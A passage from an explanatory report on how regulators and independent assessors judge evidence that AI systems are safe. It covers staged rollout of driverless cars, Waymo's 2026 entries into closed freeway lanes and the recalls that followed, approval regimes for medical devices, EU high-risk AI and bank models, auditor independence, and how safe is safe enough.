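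The manufacturer might at first work with hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, according to the health technology news site HTN. This is sensible for the first patients, because such hospitals are more likely to notice errors. But the evidence will then come from unusually well-prepared hospitals, and a tool that is safe where a specialist team checks its output every week may be less safe where nobody has time to check it. Before full authorization, the MHRA would need results from ordinary hospitals as well. Jennifer Dixon, whose Health Foundation carried out research for the commission, thinks the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

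The commission's proposal does not specify how quickly to expand. For driverless cars, Bishop and colleagues developed confidence bootstrapping, which Salako and Muhammad summarize. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict how likely a car is to operate without failure over a limited future period. The company keeps exposure small at first, and the prediction improves as failure-free miles accumulate.

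A simplified version of the calculation shows why this works. Let θ be the engineers' initial confidence that the car will never cause a serious accident under the planned conditions. If they are wrong, it causes one with probability q per mile. After n miles without an accident, the chance of completing another m miles without one is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody knows q, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. For θ = 90 percent, the table shows the highest possible chance of an accident in the next stage.

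| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the distance already driven | 0.4 percent |
| The same distance again | 2.6 percent |
| Ten times the distance already driven | 7.3 percent |

The risk is limited because a very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a slightly dangerous one is unlikely to crash soon. Smaller steps are safer but much slower. A company that started with 1,000 miles and doubled the total at each stage would reach a million miles in ten stages. If it increased the total by a tenth each time, it would need 73 stages.

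Before the car has driven any miles, the engineers can only say that the chance of an accident is at most 10 percent, which is their initial doubt. That is far too high for an unsupervised car, so the first stage needs a safety driver or a closed track. The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, so a million miles on city streets do not justify a first stage of 100,000 miles on freeways.

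### What incident reports leave out

A company's monitoring covers only what the company chooses to measure. Reports from doctors, patients, police and passengers can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. A single detailed report may be enough to establish that a type of failure exists, but reports are much less useful for estimating how often it occurs.

Suppose a tool writes a million discharge letters a year and omits a drug from 1 in 1,000. Doctors and patients notice 20 percent of these 1,000 omissions and attribute a quarter of those to the tool. If they report one in ten of the errors they attribute to it, the regulator receives five reports. A second tool makes half as many errors, but its users report every error they attribute to it. The regulator receives 25 reports about this tool and may conclude that it is more dangerous.

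A regulator could correct for some of this if it knew how many letters each tool had written and had audited a sample of them. The UK commission wants the public to be able to search for safety information on specific AI devices, including adverse incidents. Such a database would help hospitals learn from each other's failures, but its incident counts would be misleading without figures on how much each device is used. HTN reports that the commission also recommends more regular performance reporting, which could help supply those figures.

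Investigators can also look for harm without waiting for reports to accumulate. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has begun examining the use of AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that the technology is spreading quickly while its implications for patient safety are not fully understood.

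Transport regulators have an advantage, because a driverless car records its journey and its owner can search the recordings of the whole fleet. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA as a recall, though the cars often stay on the road and receive new software. The recall reports contain dates, causes and remedies, so an outsider can check whether a repair lasted.

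### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The company changed its procedures in the spring and its software in June, but the problem came back each time.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures |
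| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on June 8 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Freeway service was still running on November 9 |
| November 9 | Three more incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11 |

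In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update was meant to correct both faults and make a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The company began to resume freeway driving on June 25, before it finished updating all its cars on June 29. According to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), Bay Area freeway service had not yet returned on July 30 but was about to.

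The report does not give the number of construction zones that the cars had handled correctly, which is needed to judge a repair. If the cars had been entering 1 in 50 of the closures they met, for example, Waymo would have needed about 1,500 closures without an entry to show that it had reduced this to 1 in 500, regardless of how many millions of miles the cars drove on open freeways.

On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were driving slowly to hold back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car moved briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

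California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to bar driverless service on freeways, and announced the restriction on November 17. It called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department considered the hazard to remain despite earlier corrective measures. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

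On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It still had no permanent remedy at the end of November, so Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, 13 days before it filed the recall.

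The dates of Waymo's freeway incidents suggest that many of them were not isolated, although Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described them as "largely isolated incidents". The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, and three of the autumn incidents happened on a single day. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to do so too, whereas the drivers behind a human who misreads them may still get it right.

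The closed-lane incidents do not contradict Waymo's record of about 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record excludes freeways and counts only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Even if the record had included freeways and one of these cars had seriously injured a worker, serious crashes would have risen from three to four. Human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction would still have been about 93 percent.

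A danger concentrated in a few places can therefore barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The average is the better guide for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi on city streets, but how often the cars drive through cones matters more to a road crew working behind them. The Department of Motor Vehicles has not set a date for reopening the freeways to Waymo. It first wants proof that the company's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

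## How regulators and independent assessors judge the evidence

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from freeways because driverless cars need a state permit in California. No federal agency had to approve the same cars before they carried passengers. Other regulated industries differ just as widely in who decides whether a system may be used, what evidence the decision-makers see and whether the rules are binding.

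| Use | Who decides | What the company prepares | Who checks it before use | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, United States | The FDA | An application with a risk analysis, a description of the model and its data, and test results | FDA reviewers | The need for authorization is; the FDA's advice on AI evidence is not |
| Cars, United States | The manufacturer | Its own certification that the car meets federal standards | Nobody outside the company | The standards are, but they mainly cover equipment |
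| Cars, European Union | A national approval authority | Design documents and test results, plus evidence of safety management for fully automated cars | The authority or a testing organization it appoints | Yes |
| Bank models, United States | The bank | A validation and a monitoring plan | Experts with enough independence to be objective | No |
| Nuclear plants, Great Britain | The operator, with the regulator's permission for major changes | A safety case | Reviewers outside the project, then the regulator for major changes | Yes |
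| Stand-alone high-risk AI, European Union | Usually the supplier | Technical documents and a declaration that the system complies | Usually nobody outside the supplier | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, European Union | Depends on the product | The evidence that the product's own safety law and the AI Act require | For most medical software, an independent certification body | From August 2, 2028 |

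### Cars and nuclear plants

An American carmaker certifies its own new models as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate complaints and require a recall. This works well for brakes, because a standard can set a stopping distance that a track test can check. Driving software is harder to cover this way, because a car can meet every equipment standard and still drive into a closed lane. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some require much less than California does.

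In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated cars, the manufacturer also has to show how it manages safety during design and operation. An authority that reviews a car before sale can find a missing hazard analysis before anyone is hurt. But it cannot test the car for 275 million miles, so it has to rely largely on documents, simulations and short tests. The American approach produces real crash data sooner, but the public bears the risk while the data accumulate.

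A British nuclear operator must write a safety case to convince itself and its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, that a change is safe. People outside the project review the case, and the most significant changes need the regulator's agreement. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise operators to build on existing nuclear safety practice and to take account of the consequences of a failure and how much the AI does without human involvement. The principles create no new legal duties.

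Under this approach, an operator that uses AI to sort maintenance reports needs far less evidence than one that lets it adjust the cooling system. The second operator's best argument would probably be that a conventional shutdown system will work whatever the AI does.

### What the FDA wants to see

A manufacturer of a chest X-ray tool needs FDA authorization to sell it in the United States. Most AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

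In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what an application for an AI device should contain. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the agency regards a model, including the data used to train it, as part of how the device works. Reviewers therefore want to know where the training data came from, who labeled it and whether it represents the patients the device is for.

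The draft's advice on testing addresses several doubts in the X-ray tool's safety case. *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025) says the manufacturer should test on data from hospitals that supplied no training data, and should not clean the test data. It should choose subgroups for analysis in advance, generally including sex, age, race, hospital and equipment, so a reviewer could see separate results for portable X-ray machines. The manufacturer should also show that users can understand and work with the output.

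The draft is weaker on monitoring after release. The FDA recommends a plan for monitoring performance but generally cannot require one for a 510(k) device. It may require one for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval. For most AI devices, therefore, evidence that performance has declined depends on manufacturers monitoring voluntarily or hospitals doing their own checks.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA put it on a second-tier list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, to finish if resources allowed, and did not finish it that year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Manufacturers would be unwise to ignore the draft, because according to Lenz, FDA reviewers had already surprised applicants with long requests for this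 kind of information.

Devices built on language models are further from a settled standard. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices that August. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper would grade risk by how serious a wrong output could be and how much the device does on its own. A tool that summarizes a record would rank low, and one that changes insulin doses without supervision would rank high.

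The agency is also considering an assessment modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behavior. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example with real patients' data or a shadow deployment. Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should set the passing standard. This is a serious gap, because testing whether discharge letters omit drugs proves little until someone has decided how many omissions are acceptable.

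The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could be a good trade for errors that come to light within days, but not for a missed cancer that takes two years to appear, because thousands of patients could go through the system before anyone saw the first outcomes. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

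Many hospital tools will never go to the FDA for review, because American law generally does not treat software for administration or record-keeping as a medical device. For a tool that drafts discharge letters, the hospital may be the only organization that examines the evidence.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires similar evidence by law. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

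Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products. The law firm CMS says the dates were delayed because standards and guidance were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled how to demonstrate compliance.

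The law can require a supplier to show that its AI system complies without requiring an outside check. Under the 2024 text of Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which SpringLex reproduces, suppliers of most stand-alone systems assess themselves. According to INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, such a supplier reviews its own quality management and technical documents and declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies. Suppliers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they fully apply recognized standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess products. The omnibus has since amended Article 43, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, so suppliers should check the current wording.

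AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. For most medical software, this means review by an independent assessor called a notified body, so an outsider will examine an X-ray tool but probably not a bank's loan-scoring model. The difference makes sense if physical injury is the main concern, because a bank can reverse a wrong refusal. But a flawed loan model can affect many more people, and a refused applicant is unlikely to discover that the model treats a whole group unfairly. Authorities can still inspect a self-assessed system after release if they have the staff and a reason to look.

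According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to industrial machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. These requirements should apply by August 2, 2028.

A hospital can already require in its contract the documents that the supplier will have to prepare by these dates. It has good reason to do so, because a supplier that cannot produce a risk analysis or test results in 2026 probably has not done the analysis or testing.

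### How American banks validate models

American banks usually decide for themselves whether a model is fit for use, and examiners may review their risk management later. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 advice with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

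The guidance describes three parts of validation. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they might work as follows.

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers ask whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. If the model is too complex to follow, they can compare it with a simpler one or use tools that estimate which inputs drive its predictions.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 360 did. If defaults were independent, the count would fall between about 267 and 333 in 95 percent of such groups, so 360 calls for an explanation. A recession could be one, because it makes many borrowers default together.
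- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less reliable.

Outcomes analysis of a lending model is incomplete because the bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model that wrongly rejects good applicants can therefore score very well on it.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. Standing matters because, as with the Nimrod, finding a problem is of little use if nobody can stop the project. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code or the data, but the regulators still want the bank to understand the design and compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

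Banks do not have to follow the guidance. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers the models that banks know best how to validate but not those that are hardest to test. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

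A bank might use a language model to read an applicant's income from documents, a conventional model to estimate the risk of default, and an agent to make the decision and write to the applicant. SR 26-2 covers only the conventional model. If the language model reads an annual income as a monthly one, the conventional model can work correctly and still produce a dangerously wrong estimate.

The bank has to fill this gap itself. It could compare the extracted incomes with figures that staff have checked, plant errors to see whether later steps catch them, and test the three steps together. It could also require a person's approval before the agent refuses anyone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems, and that a named person should be accountable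 for each agent. Other laws still apply. For example, an American lender must give a refused applicant the main reasons, whatever software made the decision.

### Who counts as independent

Regulators rarely have enough specialists to examine every system, so outside assessors do some of the work. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes three degrees of independence. In first-party assurance, a company assesses itself. A second-party assessor works under a contract with the company. A third-party assessor has no contract with the company and may, for example, get the assignment from a government.

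Many people use the terms more loosely. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "third-party" for firms that sell assurance services to AI companies and their customers. By Groves and colleagues' definition, a firm that a developer hires is a second party. A hospital that receives a "third-party audit" should therefore ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop the auditor from publishing.

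Each kind of assessor needs different access. A certification body checks a product or an organization against a standard, usually before use. To judge a product, it needs the safety case, the test data and a working copy of the system, so it can run tests the developer has not seen. Certifying that a company manages AI well does not show that any particular product is safe.

An auditor checks whether a company does what it says it does, such as investigating alarms from the X-ray tool. The auditor needs to see internal records and talk to staff privately, because a written procedure does not show that anyone follows it.

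To explain a single event, an accident investigator needs the original logs and the exact version of the model. Investigators need the legal power to demand these, since the company may have reasons to withhold information, as Cruise did. It also helps if investigators do not work for the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers or airlines, so it can criticize the agencies that do.

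### When the developer pays

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can replace them. The best evidence of this comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

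In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell how much the change in payment alone mattered. Leniency is probably harder to detect in AI audits, because a judgment about a safety case is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

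A regulator could copy most of this arrangement by assigning auditors, collecting the fees and having a second team repeat some of the audits. Without a regulator, ten hospitals that want the same X-ray tool could share the cost of an auditor. The auditor would then depend for its income on the buyers, who suffer if it misses something. The developer would still have to give the auditor access, and the hospitals are most likely to secure this if they insist on it before signing a contract.

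Assessors also lack agreed skills and methods. The British roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but firms that offer independent assessment are a fairly small part of it. The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify assessors. Some also thought that standards can lead assessors to check only what the standard lists. The interviews suggest that two auditors could examine the same product in quite different ways, though they cannot measure how good AI audits are.

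Illinois passed the first US state law requiring large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits could help a hospital decide whether to trust a supplier, but they will not show how often the supplier's model leaves a drug out of the hospital's own discharge letters.

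### How safe is safe enough

Even an honest assessor with full access needs a standard to judge against, and there is no agreement on what it should be.

One view is that an AI system should be at least as safe as the system it replaces. Critical aircraft systems almost never fail, and it is hard to see why passengers should accept less because a new part is a neural network. The 510(k) route rests on a similar idea. But nobody can test software long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so this requirement can amount to a ban on complex learned systems. A ban may be right for flight controls, where proven alternatives exist, but it makes less sense for a system that warns pilots of a danger they would otherwise miss. Hospitals often don't know how safe their existing system is, because few have measured how many urgent X-rays wait too long.

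Others would accept a system once it is better than the average human. If driverless cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, replacing the drivers saves lives. But the average, like Waymo's benchmark, includes drunk drivers. If they did 1 percent of the driving and caused 30 percent of the deaths, everyone else's death rate would be about 71 percent of the average, and a car 10 percent safer than average would be 27 percent more dangerous than a sober driver. Partly for this reason, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Supporters of the average-human standard can answer that drunk drivers kill sober people too, so a sober person benefits when a drunk one takes a driverless taxi.

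The third argument is that waiting for better evidence or better cars also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled many possible futures for driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures, partly because the cars improved sooner. In some futures, the difference was more than half a million lives over several decades.

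The report shows why a regulator should not insist on near perfection. It does not justify approving cars without good evidence, because the comparison assumes that they are 10 percent safer when released. If they are more dangerous, early release causes more deaths, and a few well-publicized deaths could also turn the public against a technology that would later have saved many lives.

The more driverless cars differ from human drivers in safety, the less driving a regulator needs to see to judge them. Human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year in a tenth of American driving. If driverless cars took over that share, cars half as dangerous would save 2,000 lives a year, and cars 50 percent more dangerous would cause 2,000 more deaths. A regulator could first allow a fleet to do one ten-thousandth of the country's driving, or several million miles a week. At the rates in RAND's earlier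 report, human drivers would have about 24 reported injuries a month in that much driving. The safer cars would have about 12 and the more dangerous ones about 35, so a month or two would usually be enough to tell them apart, provided that injuries are a good guide to deaths.

If the cars turned out to be the safer kind, each month of delay would have led to about 170 avoidable deaths. That is a serious loss, but waiting ten years for a nearly perfect car would have led to about 20,000. If the cars were only 10 percent safer than human drivers, it would take nearly three years to show this with the same fleet, and the delay would lead to about 400 avoidable deaths a year. In that case, a regulator might reasonably allow a larger fleet before the proof was complete, if the cars had shown no sign of being worse than human drivers and the regulator could take them off the road quickly.
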